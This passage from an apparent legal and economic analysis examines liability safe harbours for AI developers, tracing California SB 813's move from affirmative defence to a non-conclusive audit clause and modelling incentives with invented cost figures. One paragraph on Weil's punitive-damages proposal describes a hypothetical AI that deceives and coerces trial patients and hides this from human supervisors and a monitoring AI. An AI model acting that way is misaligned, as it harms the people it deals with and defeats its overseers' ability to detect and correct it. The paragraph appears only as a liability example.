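Courts have applied the Texas statute's presumption or refused it depending on whether the federal standard covered the danger. In *Wright v. Ford Motor Co.* (2007), a reversing Ford Expedition had struck a child, and the jury had found for Ford. A federal appeals court approved the presumption because a federal standard on mirrors addressed what drivers can see behind them. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), a driver had died after her airbag failed to inflate, and her family blamed the wiring. The Texas Supreme Court refused to apply the presumption because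 the federal standard Kia relied on, for protecting people in crashes, did not govern the risk of a faulty airbag circuit. A statute for AI should contain the same condition, so that a certificate for resistance to hackers would not count in a case about medical advice.

### Limits on what the company pays

Several states offer legal protection to companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework before a data breach. Connecticut's 2021 law protects them only from punitive damages. If hackers steal customers' data, a court cannot award punitive damages against a company that had a written security programme based on a listed framework, such as NIST's, and complied with it. The customers can still recover compensation.

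The benefit is smaller than it looks because Connecticut's courts generally limit common-law punitive damages to the claimant's legal costs. They also award them only for intentional or reckless conduct, but the statute withdraws its protection if the security failure resulted from gross negligence or wilful or wanton conduct. The protection is therefore largely unavailable in the cases where a company would most need it.

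A 2025 Texas law bars punitive damages, which it calls exemplary damages, without that exception. It protects only businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and its requirements depend on their size. A firm with fewer than 20 employees needs simple measures such as password rules and staff training, whereas one with 100 or more must follow a full framework. An AI law could scale its conditions in a similar way, but a small company can release a model that reaches millions of people, so the number of users may be a better measure than the number of staff.

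The value to a frontier developer of protection from punitive damages would depend on the state. California allows these damages only on clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, so a developer that had honestly followed a good standard would seldom be at risk of them. Some risk would remain, because a jury may judge a company's conduct more harshly than the company does, as happened to Tesla.

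A cap on liability also limits compensation. The SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002, covers products and services meant to prevent or respond to terrorism. If the Department of Homeland Security approves one, the seller's total liability for all claims from a terrorist attack cannot exceed the insurance the department requires it to carry, and the seller owes no punitive damages. If AI developers had a similar cap, a single victim might recover all their losses, but thousands of people harmed by the same model might each recover only a small fraction of theirs. A cap per person avoids that result but gives the developer much less certainty about its total liability.

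Sellers can apply for a further certificate under the SAFETY Act, which gives them a rebuttable presumption that they have a complete defence. A claimant can rebut it only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when submitting information to the department. This presumption is therefore much closer to immunity than to the presumption that a posted letter was delivered. A bill's rebuttal clause is a better guide to the protection it gives than the label "rebuttable presumption".

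Courts have rarely tested the Act. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, MGM Resorts argued that the Act protected it because a security contractor had the certificate, but it settled with the victims before a court decided the point.

### Ohio's affirmative defence, and immunity

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a complete defence. It applies to tort claims (claims for wrongs other than breach of contract) which allege that a company's failure to take reasonable security measures led to a data breach. To use it, the company must prove that it:

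- had a written cybersecurity programme with administrative, technical and physical safeguards;
- designed the programme to "reasonably conform" to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 series, or to certain federal security rules that already bind it; and
- actually complied with the programme.

The company may scale the programme to its size, its resources and the sensitivity of the data. When a framework's publisher revises it, the company has a year to conform to the revision. Nobody has to certify the programme in advance. The legislature stated that the Act does not set a minimum standard, so a company that ignores the frameworks is not liable for that reason alone.

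Suppose hackers steal patients' records from a dental chain in Ohio whose written programme requires staff to install urgent updates within 30 days. The patients' lawyer finds that the chain left the vulnerable server without an update for five months. The chain will struggle to use the defence because it did not follow its own programme. If it had installed every update on time and the hackers had used an unknown flaw, the defence would probably succeed, but the chain would also have a good answer to an ordinary negligence claim.

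That overlap makes Ohio's defence easier to justify, because "reasonably conform" leaves a judge or jury to decide almost the same question as negligence law does, with the framework as a guide. For the same reason, the defence may save a company little money. It depends on disputed facts, so a court can seldom accept it at the start of a case, and the company must usually pay for the exchange of documents and expert reports. Customers can also sue for breach of contract, which the Act does not cover.

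No company seems to have won a published decision by using the Ohio defence, and no study seems to have examined whether the defence led companies to improve their security. The lack of decisions may be because companies settle most large data-breach suits early. Legislators who cite Ohio as a model can therefore show that such a law is politically feasible, but not that it works.

Utah and Iowa have passed similar laws. Utah's usefully denies the defence to a company that knew of a threat and did not act on it within a reasonable time, if the threat then caused the breach. If an AI statute had the same exception, a certified developer could not use the defence after ignoring months of staff reports that its chatbot mishandled blood thinners.

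Tennessee went further in 2024 with a law that does not require companies to follow any standard. Under it, a private company is not liable in a class action over a cybersecurity event unless it caused the event through gross negligence or wilful and wanton misconduct. Customers can still sue individually, but a person who has lost a few hundred dollars will rarely find a lawyer, so the law ends many claims in practice. Florida's governor vetoed a protection bill the same year, objecting that it would protect companies that only substantially complied with a standard and would encourage them to do the minimum.

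Immunity is easier to defend when somebody else compensates the victims. The federal PREP Act protects the makers of covid vaccines from almost all claims except those for wilful misconduct, but it also provides a public fund for people with serious injuries. Injured people have still fared poorly, because the fund has compensated only a small fraction of applicants. None of the data-breach laws described here creates such a fund, and neither did SB 813.

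### SB 813 from defence to evidence

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. On 26 March its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a scheme for certifying AI. Over the next 18 months the bill went from one of the strongest legal forms to the weakest. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the drafts and the dated history:

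| Version | Who approves the assessors | Effect in a claim for injury |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification is an affirmative defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | Attorney general | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| 5 January 2026 | A new state AI commission | None stated |
| 2 July 2026 | A differently composed state AI commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
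| Signed 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

#### The original defence

The March 2025 bill, SB 813, used the words "affirmative defense", but the protection worked like immunity with an exception for intentional misconduct. A company using Ohio's defence has to prove that it followed its security programme, whereas a defendant under SB 813 would have had to prove only that the model or application had a valid certificate on the day of the injury. A claimant would still have lost even after showing that the certifier had made a mistake or that the developer had stopped following the certified safeguards. The bill also had no exception for recklessness, which even Tennessee's law has in substance.

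Three advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, illustrated this with an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. If the system was certified and the developer did not intend the crash, the victims' families would have had no claim against the developer. The groups added that the defence would apply even if the attorney general had taken steps to remove the certifier's designation and the certifier had begun to decertify the developer.

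The California Senate Judiciary Committee compared SB 813 with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor had vetoed. SB 1047 would have required safeguards from the developers of powerful models. The committee's analysis described SB 1047 as a floor for AI safety and SB 813 as a ceiling, because certified developers would have no legal reason to do more than certification required. The committee also doubted that any certification process could anticipate every risk of a complex system that people use for many purposes.

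Supporters answered that a voluntary scheme has to give companies some reason to open their models and records to outsiders. According to the bill's findings, legal safeguards encourage responsible development, and reducing the risk of lawsuits encourages investment. The findings also cited polls in which most people wanted the government to help set guardrails for AI but doubted that it could do so alone. The academics and civil society experts who supported the bill called it a "third-way" model. After the veto of SB 1047, supporters could reasonably fear that a voluntary scheme was the only kind they could get.

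This argument justifies some reward for certification, but not necessarily a complete defence. The committee thought the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward. The advocacy groups preferred to remove the need for a reward by regulating AI developers like the makers of other dangerous products.

The defence also did not win over the businesses that stood to benefit from it. TechNet, a trade association, wanted California to rely on established standards bodies such as ISO and feared that the certifiers would exclude people with industry experience. The California Chamber of Commerce found the bill's terms unclear and thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers.

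#### The presumption of 2025

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by ten votes to none on 29 April 2025, after McNerney agreed to amend it. Under the text printed on 1 May, the developer of a certified model was presumed to have "exercised reasonable care". The text no longer protected companies that merely used the model or needed a separate exception for intentional misconduct.

Very little evidence would have overcome this presumption. The bill required only "the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". Suppose the man with the head injury sues a certified developer. The developer produces its certificate, and the judge presumes that it took reasonable care. The man then calls an expert, who testifies that 10,000 test conversations were far too few for a medical chatbot with millions of users. This evidence is admissible and contrary to the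 presumption, so the presumption no longer applies. The man then has to prove to the jury that the developer was careless, as he would without SB 813.

He would have needed that expert anyway. A claimant with no evidence of carelessness normally loses a negligence case before it reaches a jury, with or without a certificate, so the presumption made his case almost no harder. It might have mattered in the unusual case where the accident itself suggests carelessness, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, because the certificate could have offset that inference.

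The text requires only that the evidence be contrary to the presumption, not that it be convincing. A developer's lawyer could argue for a stricter reading, in which the judge must find that the contrary evidence outweighs the certificate. But if the legislature had wanted claimants to meet a higher standard, it could have required clear and convincing evidence or prescribed what they had to prove, as Texas does for products.

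The amendment thus removed most of the benefit to companies. The developer could still have shown the jury its certificate, but the ordinary rule on compliance would generally have allowed that anyway. The original defence would have protected careless developers, but the presumption the committee approved in its place gave little protection even to those who had taken care. Neither draft included an intermediate form of protection, such as a bar on punitive damages, a defence with Utah's exception for known threats, or a presumption that claimants could defeat only by proving specified facts.

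#### When the presumption disappeared

The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 23 May 2025, which stopped it for the rest of that year. On 5 January 2026 McNerney amended it again. The new draft transferred the attorney general's role to a state commission, renamed the certifiers "independent verification organisations" and struck out the presumption. The published drafts are undated, but the same draft creates the commission and strikes out the presumption, and the CalMatters history records only one amendment between 1 May 2025 and 16 June 2026, so both changes date from 5 January.

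The full Senate first voted on the bill three weeks later and passed it 31 to 7. Neither chamber ever held a floor vote on the defence or the presumption. The history contains no reason for dropping the presumption.

Official summaries can mislead on this point. The Senate's final analysis, dated 30 August 2026, still repeats an estimate of what the "rebuttable presumption" would cost the courts, although the presumption had been removed nearly eight months earlier. The estimate was also odd, because it suggested that a presumption in favour of developers might encourage people to bring claims they otherwise wouldn't.

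#### The arguments of 2026

By July 2026, after the liability protection had been removed, the Consumer Attorneys of California and the advocacy groups that had written about the drone were no longer registered as opponents. The remaining opponents represented business, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The draft before that committee would have created two levels of standards. A minimum standard would show whether an AI system met California's laws, and an advanced standard would show whether it went substantially further. Independent verification organisations would apply the advanced standard. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked this arrangement because experts could update the standards without new legislation and developers could credibly show that they had done more than the law required.

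The Chamber of Commerce replied that seven commissioners could not know enough to oversee standards for medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would go through the public procedure for state regulations. TechNet warned that companies would have to follow different, perhaps incompatible versions of "best practices" as Ohio, Connecticut and other states developed their own schemes.

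Fathom, the bill's sponsor, now relied on commercial incentives. It argued that verification would give safer companies a competitive advantage, and that other states would recognise Californian verification, which could become a national standard in practice. A competitive advantage is plausible for companies selling to hospitals or government departments, which often ask for outside assurance, but less so for companies offering free chatbots, whose users are unlikely to compare audit reports.

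Amendments in August removed both the commission and the two levels of standards, so the chamber's objection to the commission no longer applied. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had estimated that the commission's work would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. The Assembly passed the final text by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed to it the same day by 37 to none.

### What the signed law says about liability

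The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for independent verification organisations. The agency will designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Companies do not have to hire one, and the law does not certify models.

Two provisions concern lawsuits. Under one, the law does not create liability "solely for failure to comply" with a standard, so a claimant cannot win just by showing that a developer ignored a standard identified under the law. Under the other, the fact that someone performed an audit in accordance with such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a case about harm from AI. The Assembly privacy committee added this sentence in July 2026, among several amendments based on comments from interested groups.

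The second provision is close to the ordinary American rule, but it may help developers a little. It applies to any action alleging that AI caused harm, so it seems to include strict liability claims, in which Pennsylvania's courts excluded evidence of compliance. A Californian developer has a good argument that the jury should hear about its audit in both negligence and strict liability cases. A judge could probably still exclude details that would confuse or unfairly influence the jury.

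The provision can also help the injured person, because it makes the fact that a developer was audited relevant without specifying that the developer must have passed. If the auditor of the medical chatbot warned that the developer had tested too few conversations, the man's lawyer would want the jury to read the whole report. A developer that pays for an honest audit takes that risk and gets no legal presumption or defence in return.

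The wording leaves two important questions open:

- Which standards count? Earlier drafts referred to standards "published" by the state. The final law refers to standards "identified" under it, but it does not require the agency to publish a list of them. It tells the agency to identify and consider existing standards when it writes the criteria for auditors, and to consult working groups. A court may have to decide whether a standard that the agency merely considered is one that it "identified".

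- Which assessments count? The law defines a "covered AI audit" as one that checks the internal controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. Anthropic, an AI developer that supported the bill, distinguished such audits from the technical assessments of models that independent verification organisations would perform, which it compared to checking a developer's homework. The sentence on lawsuits refers only to "an audit". It does not say whether a technical assessment qualifies, or whether a designated organisation has to perform it.

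The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bill until the end partly for this reason. It argued that undefined "identified standards" would create uncertainty in court, and that juries might come to expect voluntary audits of every developer. That fear is reasonable because a claimant could not rely on the absence of an audit alone, but could ask the jury why a developer with hundreds of millions of users had declined one. This pressure is an advantage for people who want more developers to accept outside scrutiny, and it may be a stronger incentive than the presumption would have been.

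A companion bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was meant to create a state register of AI auditors. Under the summer 2026 drafts of SB 813, the scheme would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law. At the start of July, AB 1405 was waiting in the Senate Appropriations Committee. The signed version of SB 813 does not include that condition, so the agency must write its criteria whether or not the register exists.

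## How much protection to give: a worked example

The first draft of SB 813 would have ended most claims against a certified developer, but the law California eventually signed gives an audited developer little more than the right to tell the jury about its audit. A legislature choosing between these extremes needs to know how many accidents the protection might cause or prevent. That depends on how strongly the threat of lawsuits already makes developers take care, a subject economists have studied since at least the early 1970s.

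### Standards and liability together

Regulation sets a standard before an accident, while liability makes a company pay afterwards. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compared the two in a model where each company knows how much harm it could cause but the regulator knows only the range across the industry. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for every company, and its best choice is the level of care that suits a company of average danger. That standard makes the safest companies spend too much on care and lets the most dangerous spend too little.

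Under liability, each company weighs its own risk, but it may take too little care because victims may not sue or the company may be unable to pay. Suppose a company that spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. If victims sue with probability q and the company has assets of y, the company will instead minimise x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller). The two sums match only if victims always sue and the company can always pay.

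In that ideal case, liability alone is best. Regulation alone is best if lawsuits are so rare, or assets so small, that liability would not push any company beyond the standard. Between those extremes, Shavell recommends using both, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need. In his example, companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability requires each to spend $86.12 on care. If each company has $80,000 and victims sue 90 per cent of the time, the best standard falls to $70, because fear of lawsuits makes all but the least dangerous companies spend more than that. If each has $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is 50 per cent, the best standard is again $86.12, because liability would not make any company spend more.

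In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell also counts administrative costs. Liability has an advantage here, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator must also check companies that never harm anyone.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that some victims never sue or that some companies go bankrupt. In their model, a company faces negligence claims but does not know how much care a court will demand. If it is nearly sure, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing, so it tends to take more care than is worthwhile. If it has very little idea, extra care hardly changes its chance of losing, so it tends to take too little. Their example of a well-understood danger is car accidents, and their example of an uncertain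 one is genetic engineering, which is surely the closer match for frontier AI.

A minimum standard makes the company take more care because it knows no court will accept less. That helps if the company was taking too little care but makes matters worse if it was already taking too much. In a comment, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) pointed out that the argument needs one more premise, which they considered mild. Kolstad and colleagues also concluded that the best standard is normally below the ideal level of care when courts can still find a compliant company negligent.

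Both models allow a low standard because liability gives companies a reason to exceed it. A complete safe harbour removes that reason. A drafter therefore can't take a standard that experts wrote as a legal minimum, turn it into a complete defence and expect the same level of safety.

### A developer that pays for all the harm

These figures are invented. A developer is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost other people $500 million. Precaution A is a round of outside testing before release, and precaution B is a team that watches for misuse afterwards. Each costs $1 million, and B builds on A.

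| Precautions | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $5m | $5m |
| A | $1m | 0.6% | $3m | $4m |
| A and B | $2m | 0.3% | $1.5m | $3.5m |

Expected harm is the chance of the accident multiplied by $500 million. Social cost is expected harm plus the cost of the precautions. Damages do not add to social cost, because they only move the loss from the victims to the developer. The example leaves out legal fees and assumes the developer cares only about its own average costs.

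Under full strict liability the developer pays for all the harm, so its own costs equal the social cost. It takes both precautions, because B costs $1 million and saves $1.5 million in expected damages.

Now suppose the state adopts a standard that requires only A and gives any developer that meets it a complete safe harbour. The developer takes only A, since B would cost $1 million and save it nothing. Social cost rises from $3.5 million to $4 million. The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared this effect when it described SB 813 as a ceiling on safety.

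A weaker safe harbour does less damage. Let r be the probability that victims overcome it and recover in full. B then saves the developer r × $1.5 million, so it is worth taking only if r is at least two thirds. A safe harbour that victims overcome half the time would still discourage the developer from taking B.

That calculation assumes that victims are equally likely to overcome the safe harbour whether or not the developer took B. The law could instead let them overcome it only if they prove that the developer skipped a precaution it knew to be worthwhile, much as Utah's data-breach law denies its defence to a company that ignored a known threat. A developer that took both precautions would then pay $2 million for them and owe victims nothing. One that took only A would pay $1 million plus r × $3 million, so B would be worth taking if r were at least one third. The grounds on which victims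 can overcome the protection may therefore matter as much as their chance of success.

### When victims seldom recover

The man with the head injury showed how hard it can be to win against an AI developer, even with a good case. Suppose victims of the invented accident would recover damages in only 30 per cent of cases. Without a safe harbour, a developer that takes neither precaution has an expected liability of $1.5 million. Precaution A would reduce this by $0.6 million, to $0.9 million, but would cost $1 million. The developer therefore takes neither precaution, and the social cost is $5 million.

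A complete safe harbour that requires A now makes people safer. The developer can avoid the $1.5 million of expected liability by spending $1 million on A and paying for certification, so it joins if certification costs less than $0.5 million. Social cost falls to $4 million plus the certification fee. If victims recover in only 20 per cent of cases, however, the expected liability is $1 million. This equals the cost of A alone, so the developer has no reason to join.

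| Victims recover in | Without a safe harbour | With a complete safe harbour requiring A | Effect on social cost, before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of cases | A and B | A only | Rises from $3.5m to $4m |
| 60% | A only | A only | Stays at $4m |
| 30% | Neither | A only, if certification costs under $0.5m | Falls from $5m to $4m |
| 20% | Neither | Neither, because the developer does not join | Stays at $5m |

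The case for a safe harbour therefore depends on how strong ordinary liability is and how much the standard demands. At 60 per cent recovery, the developer gets protection for something it would have done anyway, while victims lose their claims and gain nothing in return.

A tougher standard helps only where liability is already fairly strong. If the standard required both A and B, a developer facing full liability would still join if certification cost less than $1.5 million, and it would be as careful as before. But if victims recovered in only 30 per cent of cases, the developer would have to spend $2 million to avoid $1.5 million of liability, so it would stay out. It would join only if victims recovered in more than 40 per cent of cases. No one has a reliable recovery rate for AI, because so few cases have reached a verdict.

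Potential victims can gain from a safe harbour even though they give up their claims. Without one, at 30 per cent recovery, they face $5 million of expected harm and recover $1.5 million, leaving a loss of $3.5 million. With one, they face only $3 million of expected harm but recover none of it. They are better off as a group, but those who are still harmed in an accident bear the full loss.

The state also need not give up the whole claim to get this result. If the safe harbour halved damages instead of removing them, a developer that took A would have an expected liability of $0.45 million. Its total cost would be $1.45 million, compared with $1.5 million outside the scheme, so it would join if certification cost less than $50,000. In that case, a complete defence may give away twice as much as the developer requires.

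A law that required A and left liability unchanged would do better than either version. At full recovery, the developer would also take B. At 30 per cent, it would take A and its victims would keep their claims. At 20 per cent, the developer would still have to take A, whereas nobody would join a voluntary scheme. A safe harbour makes more sense if legislators cannot pass such a law, as SB 813's supporters had some reason to fear.

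### Products that liability keeps off the market

So far we have assumed that the developer releases its model whatever the rules. The best economic argument for a complete safe harbour is that liability may stop companies from releasing useful products. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) model courts that sometimes mistakenly find a safe company liable. Fear of such mistakes may keep a good product off the market if it is worth more to society than the company can earn from it. A regulator can prevent this by deciding in advance which companies are safe and limiting their liability.

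In the paper's model, the regulator's finding should end liability completely if the social benefits are high enough, and only reduce damages if they are lower. The choice depends on the unsafe companies that a regulator wrongly approves. If their products would be worth having even without precautions, ending liability is still best. Otherwise, some liability should remain to discourage those companies. The paper suggests that full protection might suit vaccines and other medicines, but not aeroplanes.

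Suppose the invented developer's model would earn it $3 million and be worth $10 million to society, including those earnings. Under full liability, precautions and damages would cost the developer $3.5 million, so it would abandon the model and society would lose a net benefit of $6.5 million. With a complete safe harbour requiring A, the developer would release the model and society would gain $6 million. Half damages would produce the same gain, because the developer would pay $2.5 million in total and still profit from releasing the model.

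The argument also depends on the government being unable to subsidise useful products. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that Congress already spends billions of dollars on technology subsidies and could aim them at the most valuable AI. In his view, letting developers pass their risks to others is a badly targeted subsidy. This reply is strong for a frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since few people would want such a model on the market without precautions. It is weaker for a small company whose medical model saves lives but earns little, if no subsidy is available.

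### Harms larger than the developer's assets

A developer with $200 million cannot pay for a $500 million accident. Suppose victims win every case but can collect only the $200 million. If the developer takes neither precaution, its expected loss is 1 per cent of $200 million, or $2 million. Precaution A would cost $1 million and reduce that loss by only $0.8 million, so the developer takes neither. Under strict liability with perfect courts, it therefore has the same incentives as a richer developer would have if victims recovered 40 per cent of their losses.

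A safe harbour that required A could still attract this developer, but it could not attract a developer with assets of $100 million or less, which would have at most $1 million to lose. Liability would give such a company too little reason to take care, and the promise of removing it would not persuade the company to join.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer point out that this problem applies particularly to small firms, whereas many regulated companies are large and insured. A frontier developer can probably pay for most accidents, but not for the worst ones. If an accident caused $1 trillion of harm, a company worth $50 billion would bear at most a twentieth of the loss. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an autumn 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, cites specialist insurers who think the biggest AI companies are building up potential liabilities of tens or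 even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers sell AI cover, so they have an interest in large estimates.

### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to make developers carry insurance. Weil would require cover that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer sold it an affordable policy or investors provided enough money to cover the risk. The decision would then depend partly on insurers or investors, who would be more cautious than the developer and would charge for the risk before any accident. The report *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends compulsory insurance, but for certain AI applications.

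Even without a safe harbour, insurance could also give developers a reason to follow a standard. An insurer can charge less for a model that meets the standard, or refuse to cover one that does not, while victims keep their right to sue. According to Hindustan Times, insurers often test an AI system in simulations before selling a policy, which amounts to an audit.

The main objection is that nobody sells enough cover. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, a tenth of the harm in the invented accident. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A law requiring that much insurance today would in effect ban any developer that could not raise the money itself. Weil might accept that outcome for a very dangerous model,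 but a legislature should understand this effect before passing such a law.

Insurers are also starting to withdraw from ordinary AI risks. Most business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, and the insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk falls under such policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes a general business policy's cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the insurer Berkley went further, with an exclusion for any claim arising from the actual or alleged "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. An exclusion that broad may fail, because courts interpret ambiguous wording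 against the insurer.

It is not yet clear how many businesses will lose cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the Verisk exclusions, but that it might not be known how much they were using them until customers renewed their policies. AIG and Chubb can use them. AIG says it adopts all such standard forms automatically, so a filing does not prove that an insurer intends to exclude AI. Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, told insurers in autumn 2026 that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would recommend other insurers to its clients.

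Insurers have reasons for caution. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that US lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, though such growth is easier from a small starting number. A worse problem is that one faulty model can harm thousands of customers at once. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a hypothetical scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The underlying report compares this to terrorism insurance after 11 September 2001, when insurers lost more than $40 billion and restricted cover until governments agreed to share the risk.

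The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, such as the pharmacy chain that fine-tuned a chatbot, but they also matter for a safe harbour. If the pharmacy has no insurance and little money, the victim is less likely to collect from it and has more need of a claim against the developer. A law that also protected the developer could leave the victim unable to collect from anyone. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* predicts that exclusions will discourage businesses from using AI.

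Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set a precedent for nuclear power. It requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, limits their liability and leaves the public to bear the rest. Weil opposes this model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers or their private insurers should bear the risk of catastrophe. Public cover would help compensate victims, but it would also remove the developer's reason to worry about the worst accidents.

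### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's other remedy is to allow extra punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. Developers would then pay for the catastrophe that did not happen, because no court can collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system.

In his example, an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 patients, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the AI system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

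Current US law would make these damages hard to award. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to allow awards many times larger than the compensation. In this example the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but he considers legislation more likely. He would also prefer legislation, because developers would know the rule before anyone sued.

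A jury would also find it hard to choose between a 0.2 per cent and a 0.02 per cent risk of catastrophe, although the second figure would reduce the award from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has more information than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. That is fair, but a regulator makes one estimate for the whole industry after public debate, while two juries could give very different estimates for the same model.

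The developer in this example may also pay too little, because it pays only if a smaller, visible accident occurs. If the chance of such an accident was one in ten, the developer's expected payment before release was $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. A court could correct this by multiplying the award by ten, but each patient would then receive $200 million, which judges would be even less likely to allow.

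Weil identifies a more basic limit, which is that the threat of punitive damages will not deter developers who expect few near misses. Developers might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), a summary of his longer article, he proposes basing the damages on how much preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Measuring that would require research, which he encourages AI safety experts to do.

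The legal scholar Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the event is inadequate on its own and "in certain respects perverse", especially because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check, before an accident, that developers are investigating and reducing those risks. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill gaps.

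If a state adopted Weil's proposal, a safe harbour against punitive damages would no longer be a modest protection, because an AI law modelled on Connecticut's would remove the only part of the award meant to deter developers from risking a catastrophe.

### A strict liability bill for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for US states. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause, treating frontier AI development much as the law treats blasting. The group's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), defines a catastrophe as any of the following, in one event or over any 12 months:

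- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- at least $1 billion in property damage; or
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill covers general-purpose models that could cause such harm and whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Businesses that deploy these models would be exempt, and a developer could not shift its liability to them by contract. A developer that publishes a model's parameters would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions. Injured people and the state attorney general could sue, and all existing claims would remain.

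The Institute's best argument for strict liability is that victims would no longer have to prove carelessness or a defect from evidence that only the developer holds. In the invented example, it could raise the recovery rate from 30 per cent towards 100 per cent, which would make the developer take both precautions. Weil adds that strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new safety measures, whereas negligence law mostly requires them to use known ones.

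Critics of strict liability, including Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, worry that it could hinder innovation. Weil replies that it discourages a project only when the risks exceed the benefits. This is true only if the developer receives most of the benefits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument applies when the developer does not.

The bill also does little about harms larger than a developer's assets. According to the Institute's summary, frontier AI can cause harm no insurer could absorb, but the summary's list of key provisions includes no duty to carry insurance or keep money in reserve. A developer that could pay for only a twentieth of the damage from a catastrophe would still have too little reason to prevent it, even if every victim won in court. Adding Weil's insurance requirement would help, but only to the extent that insurers were willing to sell the cover.

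The thresholds create two further problems. The bill would not apply to the invented accident if the $500 million were all property damage, so the victims would still have to show a defect or carelessness. And because the bill counts harm over 12 months, a court might add up 100 separate deaths from a popular chatbot's bad medical advice and treat them as one catastrophe. A drafter should decide whether the bill is meant to cover such cases.

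A state that wanted both this bill and a safe harbour would also have to say which prevails. A presumption of reasonable care like the one in the amended SB 813 would leave the bill's strict liability intact, but a complete defence would exempt every certified developer from the bill.

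## Choosing a standard that can be tested

In the worked example, a developer could earn protection with "a round of outside testing", which the example didn't need to define. A statute has to specify what the testers look for and what result is good enough, and existing AI standards rarely specify both.

### Seven criteria

A standard that reduces what a company owes to injured people should have:

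1. A definite requirement. Two competent engineers who read the text should agree on what the company has to do.
2. A repeatable test. Two laboratories that test the same product should get the same result, or results within a stated margin if the product's behaviour varies.
3. A threshold for passing, which someone other than the company fixed before the test.
4. Evidence that products which pass cause less harm.
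5. A fair drafting process, in which the companies that will gain protection do not outvote the people who will bear the risk.
6. Public access to the text, so that an injured person's lawyer can read it without paying.
7. A revision rule, which settles who updates the standard, when, and how long companies have to adapt.

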